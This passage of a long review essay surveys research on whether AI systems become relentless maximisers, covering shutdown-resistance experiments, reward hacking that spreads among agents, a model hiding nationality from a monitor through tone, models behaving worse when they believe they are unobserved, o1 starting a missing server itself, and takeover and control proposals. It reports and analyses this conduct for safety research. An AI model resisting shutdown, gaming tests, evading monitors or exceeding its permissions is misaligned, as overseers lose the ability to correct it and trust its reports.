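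This also makes the results for model size harder to interpret. If accuracy on a two-answer question rises from 10% in a smaller model to 50% in a larger one, the variance share also rises from 10% to 50%. The larger model is less predictable only in that it gives the wrong answer half the time instead of 90% of the time.

The formula does not explain all of the study's results, however. Hägele and colleagues add up variance and error across many questions before dividing, so the result depends on how the mistakes are spread. Suppose a model always gets nine easy questions right and always gets a tenth wrong. Its accuracy is 90%, but its variance share is zero. If it gets each of ten hard questions right half the time, its accuracy falls to 50% and its variance share rises to 50%. So the share can rise as questions get harder, and when it does, the model has gone from making the same mistake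 every time to giving answers that vary.

The measure is also more informative when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose a model is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options. If it always picks the same wrong option when it errs, the variance share is 25%. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the share is 50%. These figures use squared error. Hägele and colleagues use a different formula for their main results, based on the probabilities a model assigns to the answers, but found similar patterns with squared error.

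### Disputes over the hot mess

The most detailed criticism came from the LessWrong user RobertM in February 2026, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argues that the researchers gave "coherent" a technical meaning and then drew conclusions from its ordinary meaning. By their definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly "coherent". A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would be highly "incoherent", even though it would hardly ever make a mistake.

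RobertM also thinks the paper emphasizes the results that support its argument. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, the variance share fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. He objects that the small networks in the artificial test missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, so their failure is not evidence about a capable system that has a different goal.

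One of the paper's authors agreed with some of this, replying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured and that some of their writing had overstated what it implied about superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" for its measure. The author also distinguished what they had measured from two kinds of coherence they had not studied, which are making few errors and making related errors within a single attempt. Coherence within a single attempt is probably closer to what people fear, since the steps of a harmful plan would need to fit together within one attempt, even if the AI chose a different plan each time.

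Sohl-Dickstein, who also worked on the paper, defends the approach because he expects measured relationships between kinds of error to be a better guide than thought experiments to how superintelligent systems fail. One commenter on RobertM's post offers a more specific argument for taking the results seriously. If training produces an AI that is very good at getting results but has the wrong goal, the AI should usually know the best way to achieve that goal, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures are then some evidence that training did not produce such an AI. Another commenter replies that the best strategy is often to act at random, as a good poker player does when deciding whether to bluff. The first commenter's argument is sound for tasks with one best answer, such as an exam question, but weaker for an AI trying to deceive people. That commenter ends up calling the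 results "extremely weak evidence" about whether advanced AI is more prone to confusion than to scheming, which seems about right.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions could be responsible for the finding on reasoning length. A short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the available answers, while a longer chain can lead to several. If so, longer attempts would vary more whichever model made them. This is a good objection to the claim that reasoning makes a model incoherent, but it matters less for predicting failures, because hard real-world problems may also allow many plausible lines of reasoning.

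*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a post by a researcher, sorts inconsistent failures by cause. A model may lose track of something important it read earlier. It may not ask a question that would have revealed a danger. Or it may understand the situation and choose badly because its values are wrong. The post proposes repeating the important information just before the model decides, and prompting the model to ask for more information. Any failure that remains after both changes probably comes from the model's values. The author expects few to remain but hasn't run the tests. They would be worth running because only a failure of values resembles the misaligned AI in the catastrophe scenarios, and the share of error due to variance can't distinguish such a failure from forgetfulness.

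### Models with consistent preferences

Other research finds that models' stated preferences are surprisingly consistent. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between two events at a time, and presented each pair in both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

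They then looked for a utility function that would fit the choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each event an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability that a model prefers the first event to the second is then

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the first event about 76% of the time. The better a function of this kind fits the choices, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

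Larger models were more decisive and had fewer circular preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the groups of three events formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of cases, because two of the eight possible patterns for three pairs are circular, so these models are not choosing at random. Mazeika and colleagues also report troubling preferences, including cases where models valued themselves above humans.

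This is good evidence that a utility function can describe what large models say about hypothetical events, but much weaker evidence that the models are maximisers. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so one with a preferential gap between two options, like Thornley's agent with the egg and the album, had no way to show it. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences, but a forced choice can make an agent's preferences look more complete than they are. A model could also rank events consistently because it has learned how favourably people write about them, though Mazeika and colleagues think the pattern goes beyond repeating training data. And a model, like a person, could rank 500 events consistently without devoting itself to bringing about the best one.

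These results do not contradict those of Hägele and colleagues, because a model may give stable answers to simple questions about what is better and still behave inconsistently during a long task. A consistent ranking would be more worrying if the model also acted on it over long periods and against instructions. But such a ranking need not be permanent. Mazeika and colleagues changed one model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new situations.

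### Runaway behaviour in simple tasks

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested directly for runaway maximising. It gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four simple simulations in which more is not always better. Each model attempted each simulation ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step the model received the full history and a separate score for each objective, then replied with one or two whole numbers.

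In the first simulation, the model harvests a resource that grows back. If the stock is P and the model takes h, the next stock is

(P − h + 1)^1.1,

up to a maximum of 20. A model that takes 5 from a full stock finds it full again at the next step, so it can collect 500 units in 100 steps. If it takes all 20 at once, only one unit grows back each time, and it ends with 119.

In the second simulation, the model has to keep a level near a target, as a body does with its temperature. Random changes lower the level by one unit per step on average. The model earns a point for each unit it adds, but whenever the level is more than 10 units above the target, the model loses 10 points per step for every unit above the target. At 15 units above, it loses 150 points per step. The third simulation has two such levels.

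In the last, the model collects two goods, and each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Ten more units earn about 8.7 points when the model already has 110 of that good, but only 1 point when it has 1,000. The model also loses points if its totals of the two goods become unequal.

The models seemed to understand all of this. They often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, and in some trials they succeeded to the end. In others, they began repeating a pattern or kept increasing one quantity while ignoring the other, even when the losses outweighed the gains. They did much better with one level than with two. But not every mistake was one of excess. In the harvesting task, GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then took too little.

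Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures systematically resemble runaway optimisers. The resemblance is real, but a model maximising its score would have stopped, because overshooting the target lost far more points than it earned. They suggest the models may instead have been imitating their own earlier replies. A model that has raised a number several times may keep raising it because that continues the pattern. Such a habit could empty a reservoir or a bank account without the model having a runaway goal, but it would give the model no reason to resist someone who tried to stop it.

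A more realistic test is Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. According to Pihlakas and Kuriakose, its creators, Backlund and Petersson, observed in 2025 that models lost coherence over long runs and could send increasingly threatening messages when things went badly. If the instructions tell a model to make as much profit as possible, ruthless dealing would show how far it will go for an objective that someone has given it. That is a serious danger in a business, but it is different from a model acquiring the objective by itself.

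All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since worked to make their models reliable over longer tasks. Success would remove many of the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues measured and the loops that Pihlakas and Kuriakose found, but we still wouldn't know what the models would reliably do.

### How far trained character carries over

Amodei's answer is to train a model's character. Anthropic gives Claude a "constitution", a document that sets out values and the reasons for them, and trains Claude to follow it. It also encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical, balanced and thoughtful person. Amodei expects this to work better in unfamiliar situations than a long list of rules. In January 2026 he thought it would be feasible by the end of the year to train Claude to almost never go against the spirit of the constitution.

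The experiment on cheating gives this idea some support, because changing how Claude saw its own behaviour was enough to stop the wider misconduct. But it also suggests that developers can easily damage a model's character by accident. Amodei suspects that training contains a vast number of such traps, some of which may be discovered only when it is too late.

He also notes that models behave differently in different circumstances, so a flaw might not appear in testing or small-scale use. The restraint of the agent Grietzer describes depends on kindness and honesty in everything it does, so a virtue that appears only in some contexts would not reliably restrain it.

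A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised when Anthropic was evaluating it. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. Anyone who relies on tests of character therefore has to ask whether the model would behave the same way if it thought the consequences were real.

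Amodei thinks hidden flaws are particularly likely to emerge as AI systems become more powerful than people, because they will then have far more ways to act, including ways to hide what they do. A model could pass every test without deception while it was weak and still behave differently once it had options that no test had included.

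## Whether capable AI can be built to hold back, and stay that way

Tests can't cover every option a model may one day have, so some researchers want restraint to come from how an agent chooses. Such an agent would hold back even if its goals were somewhat wrong.

### Satisficers that rewrite themselves

The simplest candidate is the satisficer. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes one whose goal is met once its expected score reaches a set level. If its target is nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

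Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to alter itself has an easy way to reach its target, which is to become a maximiser. In an example from the discussion below his post, Sally wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips from a game show. The show begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, he offers her ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is

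½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is too low. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore turns herself into a maximiser before the toss.

She wouldn't need to do so if she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, but then she would play exactly as a maximiser does. With a target of eight, she would have no reason to change. The argument is therefore strongest when the target is hard to reach. A satisficer with an easy target still has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser or building one, as with the lazy AI and its servant.

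Fixes to this design create other problems. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten, so it meets Sally's target even though it will almost certainly produce none. A designer can prevent this by counting no more than nine paperclips in any outcome, but the agent then maximises a capped score and may check its paperclips forever. Another participant considers a rule that the expected score must never fall below the target again. The agent could obey that rule by blinding itself or switching itself off, because it would then receive no evidence that could lower the score.

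### Picking from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact way to limit optimisation. Her example of the problem, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is a maximiser that is given the task of making money on the stock market and would do so even if it caused a crash.

Her alternative, a *quantilizer*, starts from the actions that an ordinary trader might take and how likely each one is. It ranks them by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to how common the actions ordinarily are. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, it follows that

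expected harm ≤ ordinary expected harm / q.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common trading plans. The most profitable one crashes the market and costs other people $1 billion, while the rest harm nobody.

| Agent | Chance of a crash | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trader | 0.1% | $1 million |
| Quantilizer, best 10% | 1% | $10 million |
| Quantilizer, best 1% | 10% | $100 million |
| Maximiser | 100% | $1 billion |

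The limit holds even if the designers don't know which plan is harmful, a great advantage over a list of forbidden acts. But ten times the ordinary risk is too much if ordinary behaviour is already dangerous. The design also limits what the agent can achieve. Picking from the best tenth is roughly as powerful as drafting ten ordinary plans and keeping the best, so the agent won't produce a cure that ordinary researchers would almost never propose.

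The protection also weakens when the agent makes a series of choices. Suppose a harmful scheme has six steps, and an ordinary trader has a one-in-ten chance of taking each. The trader completes the scheme one time in a million. If each step makes up the best-scoring tenth of the options at that point, a 10% quantilizer takes all six every time. Applying the rule to whole plans restores the tenfold limit, but developers would then need to know reliably how people ordinarily behave over long periods. An author replying to readers of the newsletter Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

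### Rewarding each step

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", limits how far ahead training encourages an AI to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval.

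The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, and it must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

In one test, an agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. A camera ends the game when it sees a block go in. The designers want only one block in the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the cheat takes 25, the agent earns 0.90 for the intended route and 1.75 for the cheat, so ordinary training favours the cheat. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit for blocking the camera from the points that come later, and an overseer who sees no use in the move won't approve it.

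The researchers also trained a version of Google's Gemini model to judge loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

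MONA does not stop a model from cheating in a single step, for example by flattering a user or writing a program that just prints the answers a test expects. It also leaves the model with an incentive to make its actions look good to the overseer. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the hidden signals returned.

An overseer will also reject some good ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA would have found it. In early 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose capacity for harm they considered limited. An agent trained this way would still be maximising a score, but because that score covers only the next step, the agent would have little reason to gather power for later.

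### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's example of the agent with the egg and the wedding album showed that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being open to exploitation. He wants to use such a gap to make AI safer. His proposed agent prefers good work to bad work over any given length of time, but has no preference between being shut down earlier and later.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, train models towards this. A model faces the same task 32 times, and its reward shrinks when it keeps choosing the same length of run. It gets the most reward by varying the length and doing the best work it can at each one. The researchers then tested the models on a different kind of question, such as one about a speech for a mayor, in which a model could sacrifice some quality to make a later shutdown more likely.

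| Choice | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend effort changing the odds | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score gives the speech to change the odds of early shutdown. Thornley's agent doesn't, because it compares giving the speech with staying silent separately for early and late shutdown, and finds the speech worse in both cases.

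Training moved two small language models in this direction. The average probability of interfering fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Interfering was each model's most likely answer on more than half the questions before training, and on 1% or fewer afterwards. This is encouraging because the training questions involved no uncertainty about shutdown. But a 30% chance of interfering would be alarming in a powerful system. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports that Llama became reluctant to delay shutdown even when this would have improved its work at every length.

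Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins before its normal shutdown, or 100 if it presses a button that delays shutdown. Thornley's agent presses the button half the time, averaging 51 coins, and would still press it only half the time if doing so earned a million coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Thornley has argued that such agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and the team plans to test this claim.

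Thorstad also doubts that developers need such a drastic remedy. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but drops it when asked. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running and still stop on request, especially if it treated the request as a sign that something was going wrong. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models solved mathematics problems and then learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Instructing them to comply with the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance.

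These results suggest that much of the resistance came from confusion about the task. They are less useful for judging Thornley's proposal, which he intends as a safeguard against AIs whose goals have gone wrong, because such an AI might understand the request perfectly and still ignore it. He thinks his condition will be easier to train than good values because anyone can observe how long an agent ran, but nobody has yet tested that prediction on advanced models.

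### What companies write down

MONA and Thornley's method are still experimental, and quantilizers are mostly theory. Companies build restraint into their products largely through written descriptions of how a model should behave. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a constitution that describes a character and sets no quantity for Claude to maximise.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, presented it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above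 finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

When o1 found that a server was missing from its exercise, it started the server itself. The two approaches would handle such a case differently. If the rules did not allow a model to start servers, Microsoft's code would require it to stop and report the problem. This is the opposite of the persistence that Soares expects hard tasks to produce, and testers can easily check whether a model does this. But the rule helps only where someone has written a suitable limit. A model with good character might ask for permission even if no rule mentioned servers, though good judgement is harder to test for than obedience.

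### Whether buyers will pay for restraint

When Microsoft set up its superintelligence team in 2025, it promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). Keeping that promise will lose Microsoft money if customers prefer a rival's more tenacious model. Yudkowsky and Soares expect tenacious agents to earn more, so they expect companies to build them.

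In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives reasons to expect AI that pursues goals less relentlessly. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. Similarly, a machine could reliably tidy a house by following an enormous list of responses to particular situations, without looking for strange new ways to do it. If a system does damage by relentlessly pursuing a slightly wrong goal, the buyer will often be the one harmed, which gives buyers a reason to choose a less relentless system.

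Suppose t measures how relentlessly a system pursues its goal. It brings its buyer benefits of 10t, and its side effects cost the buyer 5t². The net value to the buyer is

10t − 5t²,

which is highest at t = 1 and falls to zero at t = 2. So the buyer does not want the most relentless system available. But if the side effects cost other people another 5t², the best level for everyone together is t = 0.5. Grace accepts this, and expects the market to produce more goal-directed systems than would be best for society.

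Her argument works best for harms that buyers notice. An AI that behaved perfectly until it was sure of winning would cause no side effects beforehand, so buyers would have no reason to avoid it.

Some critics of the classic scenarios think competition would weed out "fanatical" maximisers, those willing to risk everything for a higher score. On this view, open rebellion is a losing strategy at every stage short of total victory. One critic imagines an AI that makes red paint and learns that its owners will soon convert it to making blue. A fanatic has to resist, because blue paint is worth nothing to it, and people will probably catch and delete it. An AI that doesn't mind the change accepts the upgrade and gets more computing power.

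This is a good argument if AI improves gradually and a takeover is difficult, as the critic assumes. But people can delete only the AIs they catch misbehaving. Redwood Research describes developers repeatedly punishing the misbehaviour they detect and continuing to train, until the AI misbehaves only where they can't see it. People may also reward ruthlessness, for example when an AI raises a company's share price and the company ignores how it does so.

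Carlsmith takes the commercial argument more seriously than the argument that AI systems will become ambitious by accident. Companies will want some AI systems to pursue results over several years, and an agent that refuses to break the law will find it harder to make money than one willing to break it. However, he sees little commercial demand for an AI that cares about the indefinite future. Companies mostly want an AI that pursues long-term results when told to, and they have reason to want it to obey when told to stay within the law.

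### Motives that need not be human

Carlsmith would have an AI check whether each action follows the instructions and reject any that doesn't. Its preference would be about its own conduct, like that of Grietzer's agent, so it would shut down when told to, even if that stopped it from obeying later instructions.

Carlsmith doesn't require an AI to have human-like reasons for refusing. He observes that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do so for recognisable ends, such as finishing a task or protecting their values. He had yet to see a worrying case of a model going rogue for a truly alien goal. He concedes that strange motives would make it harder to predict an AI's behaviour in new situations.

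Human-like virtues might not be enough either. Suppose an AI has a long-term goal and refuses to lie. If it has a hundred ways to seize power and ninety involve lying, its refusal to lie still leaves ten open. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor", and it would arise even for an AI with excellent human scruples if enough routes were open. He therefore wants developers to close off routes too, by limiting what the AI can do, so that its motives don't have to withstand every temptation.

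### Paying an AI to cooperate

A 2026 proposal from Redwood Research would reduce an AI's temptation to undermine its developers by satisfying those of its preferences that take few resources to meet. Developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed benefit, such as a high reward score, and a 99% chance of whatever easily provided thing it wants most. They would adjust the benefit until the AI was roughly indifferent, then provide it after every task unless they caught the AI undermining them.

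An AI with only cheap preferences would then gain from a takeover only if

chance of success > 0.99 × confidence that the developers will pay.

If an AI trusts its developers completely, it needs a better than 99% chance. If it is only 60% confident that they will keep their promises, a 59.4% chance is enough. The developers' record of keeping promises therefore becomes part of the safety system, although an AI may reasonably suspect that they have manipulated what it believes about that record.

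The proposal's author thinks the biggest obstacle is probably finding out what an AI wants. When the author tried the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own, though in one attempt it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity. The model may have been answering honestly, or it may have thought it would be wrong to admit to wanting anything.

Satisfying an AI's desire for reward may also make it lazier, if that desire kept it working after its code had failed a tenth time. Training could restore the effort, but might leave the AI wanting more than developers can easily provide. If 90% of an AI's unwanted motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the first part leaves the desire for power driving its behavior. The author does not expect the method to restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. It looks most useful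 for an earlier system that mostly wants to help and can't take over, but whose desire for high scores makes its safety research sloppy.

### Restraint in a successor

Restraint also has to survive if an AI rewrites itself or helps build its replacement. Grace doubts that systems will inevitably turn themselves into maximisers. The house-tidying machine has no response that would lead it to think about improving itself. Even a system that tries to become more consistent may fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a conflict over oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences are still circular.

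But a system can lose its restraint without any drive towards consistency, because AI models now help develop other models. A quantilizer that draws on the ordinary behaviour of AI engineers might well write a powerful optimiser, since that is part of their job. Thornley's condition covers how long the agent itself runs, so it is not enough to stop the agent from building a successor that resists shutdown. An AI that follows instructions in Carlsmith's sense will accept changes to its values, so people can correct its faults but can also remove its restraint.

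MONA handles this case somewhat better, because training gives the agent no credit for what a successor later achieves. The agent has a reason to build one only if the overseer approves of that step. But the overseer would have to recognise a dangerous design before anyone had seen it run, and a company racing its competitors might not want to pay for an overseer who often refuses.

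## Which dangers remain if no system is a maximiser

If developers overcome all these difficulties and no AI maximises a score, Marklund and colleagues' theorem about fixed objectives and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof about taking resources no longer apply. Carlsmith's argument about easy takeovers still partly applies.

Other arguments do not depend on a maximiser. In these, capable systems make mistakes, behave badly in unusual circumstances, or have faults that people notice too late. Competition can also reward conduct that nobody wants.

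### Blunders by capable systems

Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. The harm from such accidents depends largely on whether they happen at the same time. For example, 1,000 copies of a model might each run a city's water supply, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any week. If the failures are independent, about ten cities have trouble each week, and there is practically no chance that all 1,000 do. If every failure has the same cause, such as a faulty update, then on average nothing goes wrong in 99 weeks out of 100, and every city loses its water in the other week. Both cases average ten failures a week, but there are unaffected cities to help the others only when the failures are independent.

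Errors that vary at random resemble the first case. But AI agents increasingly work in groups, and a group can fail in ways its members wouldn't alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

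No program could meet both of the goals in the instructions. The test used 100 patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. To catch at least 95% of the cases, a program had to treat at least 27 patients, at an average cost of

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445,

but the budget was $1,000 per patient. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. That is 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had a gap of only 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted the first result from the second.

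Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, though this explanation worked less well for the news task. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

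When agents belong to different people, there may also be nobody entitled to appoint a leader. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separately owned agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they couldn't. Larger groups often did less. When teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

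Different simple measures helped in different settings. Adding a leader improved the use of the computing budget. When agents placed group orders and bookings, letting only a leader complete them was hardly better than a plain retry. Stopping an agent from completing an order until it had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts into successes, compared with 46% for a plain retry. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

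These are management failures, which people know a good deal about correcting. Nothing in either study comes close to a threat to humanity. But both show that testing a model alone is a poor guide to what many copies will do together, which matters more as people give agents control of more important things.

### Good conduct that depends on circumstances

Amodei worries that a model might decide it is inside a video game and act accordingly. Much smaller changes in what a model believes can also change how it behaves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

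Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did when they worked in teams and saw a record listing a teammate's cheat as accepted. When Vaid told lone agents in a single sentence that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such sentence.

Of 172 agents, 59 cheated even after an AI reviewer had reviewed a teammate's cheat and nearly always rejected it. An agent that cared only about having its work accepted would have had little reason to copy a rejected cheat, so it seems unlikely that the agents simply wanted acceptance above all and cheated once they learned how. Vaid suggests that the record both gave agents a working method and made cheating seem permitted. Measurements of the internal state of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, give some support to the second idea. On a scale from 0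 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), the model's state was at 0.49 when it saw an accepted cheat.

The behaviour also spread. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall share at 12%. In another experiment, where the system had already accepted a cheat, warnings worked much less well, and 82% of agents still cheated after receiving one.

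Scattered failures can become simultaneous in this way, as in the case where every city loses its water. But the cheating did not spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so not every model has this weakness. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, and cheating on a faulty test is very different from helping to build a weapon. The result is stronger evidence that good conduct can be fragile than that its failure would be disastrous.

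### Mistakes that people don't see in time

Engineers usually make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if this method works for AI, people will probably survive, so most of the danger lies in the cases where it fails. He has also argued that a very high estimate of the danger should rest mainly on this failure rather than on AI systems having goals. Very powerful systems will reshape the world, and people who can't correct them will have little influence over the result.

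The method can fail when people accidentally reward hiding problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, and customers are no better off. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour, does much the same. In a real example, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself in front of a ball so that it appeared to observers to be grasping the ball.

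A critic in the discussion below the essay replied that such training partly fixes problems and partly hides them, so it could still make the difference between failure and success. Suppose a model has 100 faults and its developers can see 90. Training removes 80 of the visible faults and teaches the model to conceal the other 10. The model now has 20 faults instead of 100, but the developers can't see any of them. Whether they are better off depends on how bad the remaining faults are and on whether they give the model more power because its record looks clean.

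People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works and spreads around the world before anyone discovers that it is easy to turn into a bomb. The AI would have said so if asked. It has no goal beyond answering the request, and an AI that followed instructions perfectly could do the same.

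Other harms appear too slowly for short tests to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and the damage it did took decades to emerge. But the example only partly supports Wentworth's argument, because countries did eventually notice the harm and ban it. A slow harm gives people time to respond, unless it also weakens their ability to do so. Wentworth suggests that a product could make people more stupid or aggressive, as lead did, but much more so.

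As an argument for near-certain disaster, this has two gaps. First, people can be more or less able to correct mistakes, and Wentworth's belief that this ability will almost certainly be inadequate for very powerful AI rests largely on analogies. Second, a change that people can't steer isn't necessarily fatal. Nobody steered the Industrial Revolution as a whole, and most people are richer for it. To get from lost control to extinction, Wentworth needs a reason to think that humans couldn't survive most of the possible outcomes.

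Even so, his argument is a reason for caution that doesn't depend on any theory of what AI wants. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) responds to the same concern. It argues for creating conditions in which people can test and correct AI, because long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody can check them against experience.

### Competition that nobody wants

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes how people can produce a result they all hate. He calls the process Moloch, after a god associated with child sacrifice who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In one example, rats on a fertile island spend their spare time making art until the population outgrows the food. Rats that give up art to look for food then leave more descendants, and after some generations no rat makes art, though the rats have no more food than before.

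Alexander thinks four things have kept human competition from going that far: spare resources, physical limits, people's ability to coordinate, and the need for companies and politicians to please the people they depend on. A coffee plantation, for example, has to attract workers and customers. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the owner no longer has to please the workers.

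A simple model shows how this can happen without anyone maximising anything. Suppose 1% of an industry belongs to ruthless firms that grow by 10% a year, and the rest belongs to scrupulous firms that grow by 5%. Each firm just keeps its old habits. After n years, the size of the ruthless firms relative to the scrupulous ones is

(1/99) × (1.10/1.05)ⁿ,

which reaches 1 after about 99 years. If AI made both kinds of firm grow ten times as fast, at 100% and 50% a year, it would take only 16. But if a fine cut the ruthless firms' growth from 10% to 4%, they would lose ground from the start.

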